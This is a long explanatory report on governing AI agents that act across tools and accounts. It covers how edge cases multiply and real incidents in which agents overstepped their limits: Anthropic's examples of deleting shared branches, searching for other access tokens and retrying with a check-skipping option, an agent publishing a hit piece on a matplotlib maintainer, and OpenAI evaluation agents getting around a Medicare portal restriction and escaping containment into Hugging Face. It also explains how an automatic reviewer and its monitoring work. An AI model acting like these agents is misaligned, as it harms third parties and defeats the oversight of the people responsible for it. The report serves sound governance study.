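The number of possible combinations grows faster than the number of services an agent can use. With k connected services, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs. The designer's agent in the earlier example had only her mailbox and her calendar, which form one pair. If she connected eight more services, such as her bank, her invoicing software and her clients' shared folders, the agent could move information or act across 45 pairs. Direction may matter too, because copying a bank balance into an email raises different questions from paying a bill in response to an email. Counting each direction separately gives 90.

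Each service usually has its own terms and permissions, which cover little of what happens between services. In the preprint *Who Governs the Machine?*, security specialists Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) argue that a series of authorised steps can add up to an outcome that nobody considered or approved. An agent might have permission to read a client's folder, write proposals and email other clients. If it used one client's prices to improve an offer to that client's competitor, each tool call would still pass its own permission check.

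Most of the 45 pairs will never cause a problem, and many will never occur. An agent that moves meetings, for example, has no reason to open the bank account. The number of pairs therefore shows how quickly a complete list of rules would grow, but not how quickly real cases will multiply.

Agents can also interact with one another. Kolt mentions AutoGPT, an early agent from 2023 that could start other agents to help with a task. The Cooperative AI Foundation's 2026 memo, *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance*, warns that current frameworks aren't equipped for the risks that arise when agents from different companies interact. If an agent had also been answering the client's emails, the two agents could have settled the question of the sixty days without either firm knowing it had come up.

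### The person who used to settle the doubt

Offices have always produced doubtful cases, and many of the edge cases that now look new may be ones that people used to handle informally. A human assistant who read the client's email would probably have told the designer about the new payment terms, or confirmed the date and ignored the rest. Either way, the doubt would have disappeared within a minute, and nobody would have recorded it.

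If an office takes N actions, a share p of them are doubtful, and whoever handles those cases has the sense or authority to quietly settle a share s of them, then N × p × (1 − s) cases remain unsettled. If the office's staff would settle 95 per cent of the doubtful cases but agents doing the same work settle only half, the number of unsettled cases rises tenfold, even though the office takes no more actions and doubt is no more common. A fall in s can therefore matter as much as a large rise in N.

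An approval prompt doesn't replace the person who used to do the work. In the experiment with professional testers, people who only had to click "approve" stopped about one dangerous command in seven. Someone approving a finished email reply can skip the original email, which an assistant would have had to read to write the reply. Supervisors may also struggle to catch up afterwards. Kolt argues that the usual ways of monitoring a human agent might not work for software that acts at unprecedented speed and scale or does things its supervisors would never have thought to look for.

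### The same error in many places

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, while human assistants make different ones. Assume that in one month 10,000 clients each slip a new payment term into a friendly email, and that a human assistant wrongly accepts it 1 per cent of the time. If the assistants err independently, about 100 of them will accept, and the total will almost always fall between 70 and 130. Then assume that one model answers all 10,000 emails, with a 1 per cent chance of a flaw that makes it accept every time. The expected number of mistakes is still 100, but the model will make either none or 10,000.

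Real models fall somewhere in between, since the emails will differ and the same model can answer the same email in different ways. The example shows that sharing a model needn't raise the average number of cases, but it makes them arrive together, which is worse for anyone who has to deal with them that month. It also lets a developer who finds the flaw correct it everywhere at once, which nobody can do with 10,000 assistants.

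Shavit and colleagues list correlated failures among the indirect effects of wide adoption of AI agents. Such failures have already been expensive with older software. In 2024, a faulty update to CrowdStrike's security software crashed Windows computers around the world, and Kurtz and Krawiecka put the losses at between $5.4 billion and $10 billion. No AI agent was involved, so their description of the cause as an ungoverned automated agent is misleading, but the outage is a good example of one error reaching many organisations at once.

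### Why can't someone write the rules beforehand?

If more actions bring more doubtful cases, writing fuller instructions and policies can reduce the doubt, but only to a limited extent. Lawyers and economists have studied these limits in contracts for decades, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, apply their findings to AI. They conclude that it is routinely impossible to write a complete contract, one that states what each party must do in every possible situation. Their example is a contract to deliver a hundred pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties surely didn't mean to require delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

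Some gaps exist because people can't imagine every situation, because describing one precisely would take more work than it was worth, or because no court could check whether it had occurred. People also leave gaps on purpose, expecting to renegotiate or let a court decide when they know more. A better drafter could close some of these gaps, but not all. The designer could have written a rule about payment terms if she had thought of it. But a client might also bring up discounts, deadlines, exclusivity or many other things in an email, and writing rules for them all would be too much work just to get a meeting moved.

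Contracts work despite their gaps because people fill the gaps in similar ways. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield discuss a standard example of a robot that earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. If a vase appears in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward doesn't account for vases. A person hired under the same terms walks around the vase. She understands that the agreement implicitly forbids breaking things, and that she may have to pay for the vase, lose her job or feel ashamed if she breaks it. No fixed rule about vases could replace this understanding, since perhaps nobody cares about the vase if the boxes hold urgent medical supplies, but the patients may care a great deal if they believe it is sacred.

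The paper is about reward functions, the mathematical statements of a goal that developers use to train some AI systems. A company's list of what its agents may do has the same limits. The robot also differs from today's agents because a language model's training data includes many descriptions of broken vases, so an agent built on one would probably avoid the vase. Current agents fill many gaps sensibly, which must keep p lower than it would otherwise be. Judging how far a person's consent extends seems harder, and errors in that judgment account for most of the misses that Anthropic examined in its automatic review.

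Charles Perrow, an American sociologist, reached a similar conclusion about machines in *Normal Accidents* (1984). One of his main cases was the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. Each of these failures was small, and no one had planned for the combination. Perrow argued that such accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways that designers can't fully foresee, and where one event follows another too quickly for people to step in.

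An agent with several accounts has both properties to some degree. Text in an email can affect a calendar, a contract and a payment within seconds. But many agents fit the description badly. A coding agent's edits can interact in baffling ways, yet its user can usually restore the old version and so has time to work out what happened. Perrow's explanation therefore applies best to agents that send, pay or delete. It also suggests slowing the sequence down. If the designer's mailbox had held every reply from the agent for an hour, she might have seen the sixty days in time.

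Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they follow from how a system works, not because they happen often. Major nuclear accidents are rare. His theory and the theory of incomplete contracts both explain why p can't be zero and why the next case will often be one that nobody listed. Neither gives a reason to think that p is large, so the claim that edge cases will become routine still depends on the count.

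### Where the arithmetic can go wrong

The formula for a run holds only if the actions are independent, meaning that a doubtful case at one action doesn't make another more or less likely. In practice, doubtful cases probably cluster. Reformatting a table may never raise a question of authority, while negotiating with a supplier may raise one in every message. An early misunderstanding can also affect everything that follows. If an agent wrongly concludes that it is allowed to accept new terms, it may keep accepting them throughout the job.

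Clustering can greatly reduce the share of runs that contain an edge case without changing the expected total. Take 100 runs of 1,000 actions each with the assumed p of 0.001, which gives 100 expected cases. If the cases are independent, about 63 of the runs will contain at least one. But if five runs contain twenty cases each and the other 95 contain none, the total is still 100 while only 5 per cent of runs are affected, and most users could truthfully report that they had never seen an edge case. N × p still gives the expected total because averages add up whether or not the events are independent, but the 63 per cent figure depends on independence.

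The expected count, N × p, may not rise with N, because p may fall. If p halves every time N doubles, the count stays the same. A firm that went from 100,000 actions a day to 1.6 million would still have a hundred cases a day if p fell from 0.001 to 0.0000625. That is a sixteenfold drop, but software has improved by larger factors.

Anthropic reported that human interventions per session among its own staff fell by about 40 per cent between August and December 2025. Assuming the number of sessions doubled over the same months, total interventions would still have risen by about 22 per cent. Interventions are an imperfect stand-in for edge cases, since most probably concerned technical matters. Better models should reduce misread emails and failed commands faster than they reduce doubts about authority, because an agent that understands an email perfectly may still have no way of knowing whether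 the designer would accept sixty days.

As agents become more reliable, people also give them harder tasks with vaguer instructions, which pushes p back up. The falling-error objection therefore holds only if agents improve faster than their actions grow in number and difficulty.

### Agents can stop and ask

If an agent is unsure whether the designer would accept sixty days, it can ask her. In the formula, asking raises s, the share of doubtful cases that somebody settles in time. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and Anthropic found that its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did. This is the best evidence that an agent's caution can increase along with its doubt.

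The reasons for these stops weaken the evidence. Claude stopped to clarify a vague or incomplete request in 13 per cent of cases, to ask for missing passwords or access in 12 per cent, and to get approval before acting in 11 per cent. These make up just over a third of the stops, and many of them concerned purely technical matters. In most of the others, Claude offered a choice of approaches or gathered test results. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as Plan Mode, in which it proposes a plan before starting work, may affect the numbers.

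Asking twice as often may also be too little. If the hardest tasks took ten times as many actions as the simplest (an assumed figure), an agent that asked twice as often per task would ask only a fifth as often per action. Whether that is enough depends on how many of the extra actions are doubtful, which the figures don't show. More importantly, an agent can ask only about doubts it recognises. The designer's agent saw a friendly request to confirm two things, so it confirmed them without asking.

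If agents learned to ask in half of all doubtful cases, the number left unsettled would halve, which would cancel out one doubling of N. To offset a second doubling, they would have to ask in half of the cases they still missed. At some point the questions would become a burden, and a user who gets a hundred a day may answer them as carelessly as people now answer approval prompts. Asking is therefore valuable when a user has a few long jobs running, but much less so when a company has thousands.

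### The case for slow change

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, give strong reasons to doubt that any of this will happen quickly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and other inventions that took decades to change the economy. Factory owners gained little from replacing steam engines with electric motors, and saw large gains only after they redesigned buildings, production lines and jobs around electric power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, limited by how fast people and institutions can change rather than by how fast models improve.

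Narayanan and Kapoor think the limits are tightest where mistakes are most serious. A hospital or bank needs evidence that a system works in its own conditions, and must train its staff and satisfy its regulators. They also expect companies to keep AI systems under control because unpredictable behaviour is bad for business. On this view, N will grow slowly where an edge case could do real damage, and organisations will have years to reduce p.

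The usage data fits this account well, since agents still work mainly in software engineering and even their most autonomous actions mostly carry little risk. Routine checks on whether a computer system was working scored 8.0 out of 10 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk, while monitoring email and alerting people to urgent business messages scored 7.5 and 1.7. The clearest example of high autonomy combined with high risk was a group of attempts to plant hidden code that would leak access keys, which scored 8.0 and 6.0. Anthropic suspects that many such actions were security tests, and the figures include very little dangerous work that agents really did by themselves.

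Anthropic expects agents at the extremes of risk and autonomy to become more common as other industries adopt them. Because it sells agents, Anthropic has reasons to predict that their use will spread, but no obvious reason to predict that they'll be used dangerously. It also warns that reassuring averages can hide unusual deployments where a single error would be serious.

Actions that are each low-risk can add up to a high risk. Chan and colleagues point to evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have contributed significantly to higher rents across the United States, though a slightly higher rent for one flat would score very low on a ten-point risk scale. The algorithm was not an agent in today's sense, but agents that set prices or negotiate terms for many customers could have the same effect.

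Chan and colleagues considered the objection that unreliability would deter companies from deploying agents. They granted that the technical obstacles were real and did not claim that vastly more agentic systems were close. They still expected companies to deploy agents before the problems were solved, with the obstacles "surpassed or ignored in the pressure to deploy". They expected this partly because an agent that needs fewer people is cheaper to run, and the first company to adopt it gains an advantage over competitors.

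So far each side is right about a different part of the economy. Programmers adopted agents within a few years, while medicine, law and finance have moved much more slowly. What happens next will probably depend on who pays for agents' mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong when the company that deploys an agent bears the cost of its errors, as a bank does if its agent sends money to the wrong account, but weaker when somebody else bears it. In an example from Shavit and colleagues, a user asks an agent to buy ingredients for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The user bears the cost of the ticket, and the company that sold the agent loses nothing except perhaps that user's business.

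Slow diffusion is also a stronger reason to expect disasters to stay rare than to expect the same of doubts about what an agent may do. Anthropic's low scores measure how much harm an action could do, not whether anyone had permitted it. For example, an agent that sends meeting reminders may mention a participant's illness as the reason for a new date. Whether it was allowed to do so is a governance edge case, even if nobody complains. Most of the coming cases may well be this small. People will ignore many of them, and a company can settle the rest with a sentence in its policy. Repetition may even help, because people are more likely to make a general rule for a question that comes up every day.

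### What data would show the direction?

Brookings' *Agentic AI Evaluation*, a research programme with Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, is based on the premise that effective governance depends on the ability to measure. Someone would need to publish figures for both N and p over several years to show whether N × p is rising or falling.

Testing whether rare cases are becoming routine would require two measurements. The first is the total number of actions that deployed agents take, broken down by field and kind of action so that ten thousand file edits don't obscure ten payments. The second is the share of those actions that raise an unsettled question. To estimate it, reviewers would need to judge a random sample of sessions by the same question: did the instructions, contract or policy settle whether the agent could do this? They should work separately,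 and how often they disagree would also be informative. They should record whether a person or the agent resolved the doubt before acting. They should also record whether the same question had come up before, because the number of new rules needed depends mostly on how many different questions arise, rather than how often each recurs.

The sample would have to be large. If p were 0.001, a sample of 10,000 actions would contain about ten cases, and a real fall to about five would be hard to distinguish from chance. With 100,000 actions, a fall from about 100 cases to about 50 would be clear. Judges could read fewer actions if software first picked out the likely cases, but they would also need to check some of the sessions it passed over.

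No developer appears to publish either series. Anthropic's sample of almost a million tool calls was big enough, but because its size was fixed, it can show only the share of calls in each category, not the total number. None of the published categories covers unclear permission. The calls also aren't linked to each other, so someone reviewing an action may not see the instruction that would settle whether it was allowed. To protect customers, Anthropic's privacy rules remove any group of actions that too few customers perform, which filters out rare cases before anyone can count them.

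The companies that run automatic review are probably closest to having usable data. Their software already compares actions with what the user asked for, so they could report how many actions in every thousand it blocks because the user never authorised them. That rate also changes whenever a company makes its reviewer stricter or more lenient, so it would be useful only alongside a fixed set of test cases. Public lists of incidents can't replace this data because they include only cases that somebody noticed and reported, and they don't record how many actions agents took in the meantime. A longer list may therefore mean a higher p, a higher N or more people paying attention.

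## What has happened when agents acted across tools and accounts?

By the end of 2026, AI agents had deleted shared code, published an attack on a volunteer programmer, given advice that exposed internal data at Meta and broken into an Australian government website. Each agent was working on an assigned task and, as far as anyone has shown, nobody approved the step that caused the trouble. The damage was mostly modest, but it was harder to settle who should have stopped the agent and who had to tell those affected. The break-in came from an unreleased model that OpenAI was evaluating, so it is weaker evidence than the other cases about the products people use.

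### Everyday cases at Anthropic

Anthropic's engineering post on auto mode lists three incidents from the company's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. One agent misread an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are separate lines of work on a code project that colleagues share through a server. Another uploaded an engineer's GitHub access token, which works like a password, to an internal computing cluster. A third tried to change the structure of a live database. Anthropic classes all three as overeager but does not describe the damage or the repairs.

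The post also describes five cases that Anthropic adapted from the log to show what automatic review should block. These are illustrations, so they aren't evidence that the software stopped these actions in real sessions. (The billing case described earlier, in which an agent chose full administrative control, was a real block.)

| Situation | What the agent did | Why automatic review should block it |
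|---|---|---|
| The user wrote "clean up old branches" | Listed the shared branches, selected some by a pattern in their names and issued a command to delete them | The request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own computer |
| The user wrote "cancel my job" | Found the running job with the most similar name and tried to delete it | It may have been the wrong job, or someone else's |
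| A login error interrupted a task | Searched settings and configuration files for other access tokens | The tokens may have been for a different task |
| A script needed debugging | Tried to share the script through an outside website | The user may have considered it confidential |
| A safety check stopped a software release | Tried again with an option that skips the check | The release could affect systems that other people use |

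"Clean up old branches" clearly permits the agent to delete something, but leaves open what counts as old and whether the shared copies are included. A human assistant would probably have asked. "Cancel my job" clearly permits a cancellation, but the agent may not know which job the user meant. Anthropic distinguishes overeager actions from honest mistakes, in which an agent misjudges who owns something or how much an action will affect. If the job belonged to a colleague, the user had no authority to cancel it, however clearly they phrased the request.

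The search for other tokens is the easiest case to judge. The agent could read the tokens, but being able to read them didn't give it permission to use them. It should have reported the login error and asked.

When there is such doubt, Anthropic's reviewer has a strict default of treating whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under this rule, a request to clean up branches doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch, and "can we fix this?" is a question rather than an order. The rule is harder to apply when the user has said something close to consent. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user says "Clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed change to a project's code). The user asked for a clean-up but didn't mention overwriting the code's shared history, which an agent might do to get a tidy result.

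The reviewer also has limited information, because it sees only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to approve something. It doesn't see the results of the tool calls either, which protects it from prompt injection. But without those results, if the agent tries to cancel a job whose number the user never mentioned, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked the number up or invented it.

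Permission is even harder to trace when one agent delegates part of a task to another. The second agent receives the first agent's instruction as if it came from a user, so a task that no person wanted can look authorised. Auto mode therefore checks the task when the first agent delegates it, while the original request is still available for comparison.

### The agent that attacked a matplotlib maintainer

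In February 2026, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a free Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the pull request on 11 February (Manita and Amari, 2026, *Regulating the Machine Contributor*). Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that matplotlib requires a human in the loop for new code. The project had also set this task aside for beginners, and he had spent longer writing it up than it would have taken him to do it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile to be worth having.

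The agent responded with a post of about 1,100 words on its own website, titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". In it, the agent accused Shambaugh of insecurity and of protecting his little fiefdom. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* quotes the agent's complaint that he had rejected the code because he had decided that "AI agents aren't welcome contributors". The agent then linked to the post in the discussion of its rejected code (Willison, 2026).

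Six days later, the agent's operator came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh published their statement. They had run the agent on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform, in an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts. They told it to find and fix bugs in scientific software, respond to comments on GitHub and blog frequently about its work. When it reported a comment, they usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The agent could therefore publish posts without anyone's approval. The isolated machine protected the operator's personal data from the agent, but it didn't protect anyone else.

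The operator denies ordering the attack and says they didn't read the post before it appeared. Their statement includes the clause "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", although the context suggests that a "not" is missing. Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20 per cent chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was pretending to be an agent. His best evidence is the account's activity, which continued day and night for 59 hours. He worked out from GitHub data that the post appeared eight hours in.

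That pattern is good evidence that software was running the account, but much weaker evidence that nobody asked for the post, because the operator could have sent a one-line instruction at any time. A log of the operator's messages might show whether that happened, but Shambaugh had only the agent's public activity on GitHub. 404 Media also cautions that people overhype such agents, and that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, contained a lot of human activity presented as AI behaviour.

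The agent's standing instructions don't make clear what it was allowed to do either. OpenClaw keeps them in a text file called a soul document, which the agent can edit. The file included "Don't stand down" and an order to champion free speech. The only real rule, according to the file, was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". A personal attack on a volunteer arguably broke that rule. But the operator had repeatedly told the agent to handle comments on its own, and doesn't know when "Don't stand down" was added to the file or whether the agent wrote it.

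Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. His count is rough, but it suggests that the post persuaded some readers. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then covered the story using quotations attributed to Shambaugh that an AI tool had made up. It withdrew the article and apologised.

Matplotlib's policy settled whether the agent could contribute code, but it didn't cover what an agent might publish elsewhere about the person who turned it down. The gap was wider at SymPy, a mathematics library to which the same agent had offered code. SymPy's AI policy was written for cases where a human operates the tool and takes responsibility, but someone wrote on the project's mailing list that "in the agent case no human will be held accountable". A proposed amendment had failed by May.

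The agent published an apology within the same 59 hours but left the attack online. The operator, who could have stopped the agent at any point, told it only that it "should act more professional" and kept it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh then asked the operator to shut it down, and the account went quiet. He has clues about who the operator is but has not published them because he wants to avoid a witch hunt, so the operator has faced no public consequences.

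### The forum advice at Meta

In March 2026, a software engineer at Meta asked an internal AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval, according to The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert*, which cites internal messages and an incident report. Only the engineer was supposed to see the answer, as The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) explains. An employee followed the advice, which was wrong, and for almost two hours staff had access to company and user data they weren't authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating.

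Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent had only answered a question. A footer identified the agent as automated, and the employee's reply showed they knew this. Clayton said the incident would not have happened if the engineer who acted on the advice had checked further.

This defence is partly right. In *Governing at Machine Speed*, a proposal for automated enforcement of AI policies, Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026) call the AI itself the failure mode, but the data stayed protected until a person followed the advice. The result would probably have been the same if the engineer had pasted the answer into the forum. Requiring approval would have prevented this only if the engineer had spotted the error, but it would also have given the answer an author who could be asked about it, which matters when a company has to decide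 whose mistake it was. Clayton blamed the employee who acted, but that leaves open what the engineer had authorised when they asked for an analysis.

A month earlier, another Meta employee had asked an OpenClaw agent to sort through her inbox, and the agent itself deleted emails without permission. It can be unclear whether sorting an inbox includes deleting emails, just as it can be unclear whether cleaning up branches includes shared ones.

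### An evaluation that reached an Australian government website

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) describes it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

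The agent was an unreleased model, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), which cites OpenAI's statement that the breaches occurred during an evaluation. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents the government released to parliament, describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. OpenAI found the incident while reviewing both evaluation and training runs, which may explain why some coverage mentions training. The case is therefore evidence of how an agent behaved in a test, although the website it reached was real.

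The OpenAI agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare portal, where it was also denied some information but found a way around the restriction. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that it had accessed patient records, personal information or passwords. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the situation "obviously unacceptable", while his deputy, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

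The public learned of the break-in 97 days after it happened. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by 12 August, within 54 days, but took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff found the email the following afternoon during a daily check. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September, rated its impact as low and took the portal offline that evening. Prime Minister Albanese's office was told on 19 September, and he announced the break-in five days later.

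Nobody had settled in advance whom OpenAI should tell, or how quickly. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand the facts first. He said staff had contacted their technical counterparts because they treated the matter as a technical one, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. He apologised and promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties in future even if it had only partial information. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email.

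In September, ministers believed that the agent's contact with three other government websites had been entirely normal. By the October hearing, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, on at least five federal and state government websites.

In August, before the government knew about the break-in, Parliament had set up the committee that held the hearing. On 12 October the committee sent early advice to Albanese, recommending that independent experts work inside leading AI companies and report safety findings and incidents. It also wanted companies to give security agencies early access to new models as a condition of training them in Australia, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

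On 10 November the Australian government announced plans for mandatory standards and a new AI safety regulator. Companies developing the most advanced models would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly. The government also accepted every recommendation from its own review of the break-in, including one to consider reforming criminal law. Báo Quảng Ninh's *Australia thành lập cơ quan quản lý an toàn AI* notes that it was still unclear whether the break-in had violated any Australian law.

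The committee's final report followed in late November, and Dynamic Business covered it on the 24th in *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. The report makes 46 recommendations, including clear deadlines for reporting incidents and "employee-like access" to AI companies' systems for evaluators. As the law firm Piper Alderman notes in *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026), none of them changes the law by itself. The case was therefore still partly unresolved in early December, with legislation expected in 2027.

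A reporting deadline would have shortened the 29 days that OpenAI waited after recording the break-in, but not the weeks before that, when it hadn't noticed the break-in. Monitoring matters more for that earlier delay. Kwon said OpenAI now watches models in real time during tests, with an alarm for unintended use of the internet, and that this allowed it to warn the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours.

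### Tests with the safeguards turned down

OpenAI was searching its records because of a more serious incident in July 2026, when its agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. DeBardeleben (2026) reports in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that OpenAI had instructed the system to pursue advanced hacking in an evaluation called ExploitGym, reduced the models' usual refusals to help with hacking, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The isolation failed, and the system compromised Hugging Face's live infrastructure while looking for solutions to the test.

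DeBardeleben objects to saying the model "went rogue", because it kept pursuing the goal OpenAI had given it after the barriers around it failed. He thinks the important question is how a test came to have power over another company's computers. This is a good point, and it also shows why the case is mainly a containment failure rather than a governance edge case. The limits of permission were clear, since OpenAI could not have authorised anyone to enter Hugging Face's systems.

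Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, none of which a person had individually directed. Approving each one would have taken about 49 hours at ten seconds per action. Step-by-step approval isn't a realistic safeguard for a system working at that pace, though a person might have noticed the first few actions outside the test.

The Medicare break-in did less damage but is more relevant to everyday use. Nobody had asked that agent to hack anything. It was looking up statistics, as millions of people might ask an agent to do, and treated a refusal as an obstacle to get around. But it lacked the safeguards of a public model, so we can't tell from this case how often a released product would do the same.

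The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, measured how often agents took unsanctioned actions, meaning actions that nobody had permitted. With safeguards switched off, 10 of its 122 test runs (8.2 per cent) produced a total of 19 such actions. This rate can't be applied to ordinary sessions, for several reasons.

Ordinary products have their safeguards switched on, and it is unclear how many of the ten runs these would have stopped. Testers also tend to choose tasks in which an agent could plausibly misbehave, while most ordinary sessions offer little opportunity. If, for illustration, safeguards stopped nine in ten such cases and one ordinary session in a hundred offered a similar opportunity, the rate would fall from 8.2 per cent to about eight sessions in 100,000. With less favourable assumptions, it would be much higher.

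The 8.2 per cent figure is a share of runs. It doesn't measure the share of tool calls that go wrong, because a run can contain many actions. There were nineteen unsanctioned actions in ten runs, so some runs contained more than one. The sample of 122 runs is also small. Even if they were a random draw from all similar tests, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere between about 4 and 14 per cent. The result is good evidence that unsanctioned actions are not flukes under those conditions, but a deployed product would need its own measurement.

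### What incident counts can show

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 recorded 362 AI incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi. That is an increase of about 55 per cent, although they give 56.4. The count covers all kinds of AI, so it can't show how many incidents involved agents.

The rise in recorded incidents doesn't show that AI became more dangerous to use either. The expected number of recorded incidents is N × h × r, where N is the number of times people use AI systems, h is the chance that one use causes harm, and r is the share of harmful cases that somebody notices, reports and adds to the list. If N tripled, h fell by almost half and r stayed the same, the total would still rise by about 55 per cent.

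The Australian case shows how much the number of reported incidents depends on how thoroughly a company searches its records. OpenAI's agents entered the Medicare portal in June, but nobody could have counted the incident until the company searched for it. In the autumn, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data, and it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. A company that searched less would have looked safer. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breaches of Australian government websites. That is more reassuring than silence from a company that hasn't looked, but it still depends on how well the search worked.

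Many organisations couldn't carry out such a search. In a March 2026 survey by the consultancy EY and the AIUC-1 Consortium, which Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi cite, only 38 per cent of organisations monitored AI traffic from start to finish, and 17 per cent monitored what agents sent to each other. Among companies with revenue above a billion dollars, 80 per cent had documented risky behaviour by agents, such as unauthorised access or exposure of data. That category is broad, and much of the behaviour may have done no harm. Even so, the few hundred incidents made public each year are probably a small part of what companies know about.

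Companies and governments also have reasons to keep incidents quiet. Information Age reports that while Services Australia was still investigating, its chief information security officer told the minister's office he would ask OpenAI to publish nothing without mutual agreement. Such caution can be justified, because announcing a weakness before anyone has fixed it invites attacks. But if OpenAI had kept quiet and the government had decided that a low-impact incident wasn't worth announcing, nobody else would have heard of it.

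The incidents that become public are unlikely to be typical. Shambaugh had a blog, technical knowledge and the time to write his first response within a day. Meta had a formal system for rating security incidents, and someone there was willing to share an internal report with a journalist. The freelance designer in the invented example might discover the sixty-day payment terms only when an invoice was late, and she would have no reason to report them to a database of AI incidents. Cases where permission was unclear and someone lost a little money or was embarrassed are probably the most common kind, and the least likely to be recorded.

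The number of incidents also depends on what counts as one. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, groups Shambaugh's account and several others under a single matplotlib incident, which avoids counting a famous case many times. Deciding what to count is harder in the case of OpenAI's agents in Australia, which could be one faulty evaluation, five affected websites or a much larger number of unauthorised actions.

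A rate also needs a denominator, and the obvious candidates don't work well. Manita and Amari cite a count of more than 41,000 OpenClaw installations exposed to the internet. Dividing the single matplotlib attack by that number gives a rate of about one in 41,000, but the count leaves out installations that weren't exposed, includes some that may have hardly been used, and covers no fixed period. The number of attacks is also uncertain, because other agents may have published attacks on people who never found them or never learned that software had written them. In IBM's 2026 survey of data breaches, incidents involving an organisation's own AI models rose from 13 to 21 per cent of all breaches. That percentage has a proper denominator, but it measures AI's share of breaches rather than how often an agent's action leads to one.

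Incident lists are more useful for learning what can go wrong than for learning how often it does. One well-documented case can show that an agent with a blog and no reviewer can harm a stranger's reputation, or that a company may take weeks to notice what its own agent did. Several similar cases can show where a rule is missing. For example, the deleted branches and deleted emails show that one is missing for vague requests to tidy up.

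Mandatory reporting would make the counts more complete. The Australian committee wants to encourage honesty by barring regulators from basing penalties on certain information that companies must hand over, though regulators could still investigate independently. If the rules take effect and work as intended, the number of recorded incidents in Australia will probably jump in the first year, even if agents behave better than before.

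## Whose permission does an agent need to enter an account or a website?

American law hasn't yet settled whose permission counts when a user lets an AI agent into an account but the website forbids it. In August 2026 a federal appeals court sided with Perplexity in *Amazon v. Perplexity* because it thought the user, rather than the company, was entering Amazon's computers. The ruling covers only one product design and one kind of claim, so websites can still try to keep agents out through their contracts with customers, and agents designed differently may fare worse in court.

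In most of the incidents described so far, an agent did something that its user or operator had not clearly permitted. Here the user approves, but the website objects. Suppose the freelance designer's email service banned software from sending messages. She would have allowed her agent into the mailbox, and the service would have refused it. Each would have a reasonable claim to decide, because the account is hers but it sits on the service's computers.

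### The law before AI agents

The main American law on entering other people's computers is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), which dates from 1984. Congress aimed it at hackers. It punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by going beyond the authorisation they have. A company can also sue under it if the access caused losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

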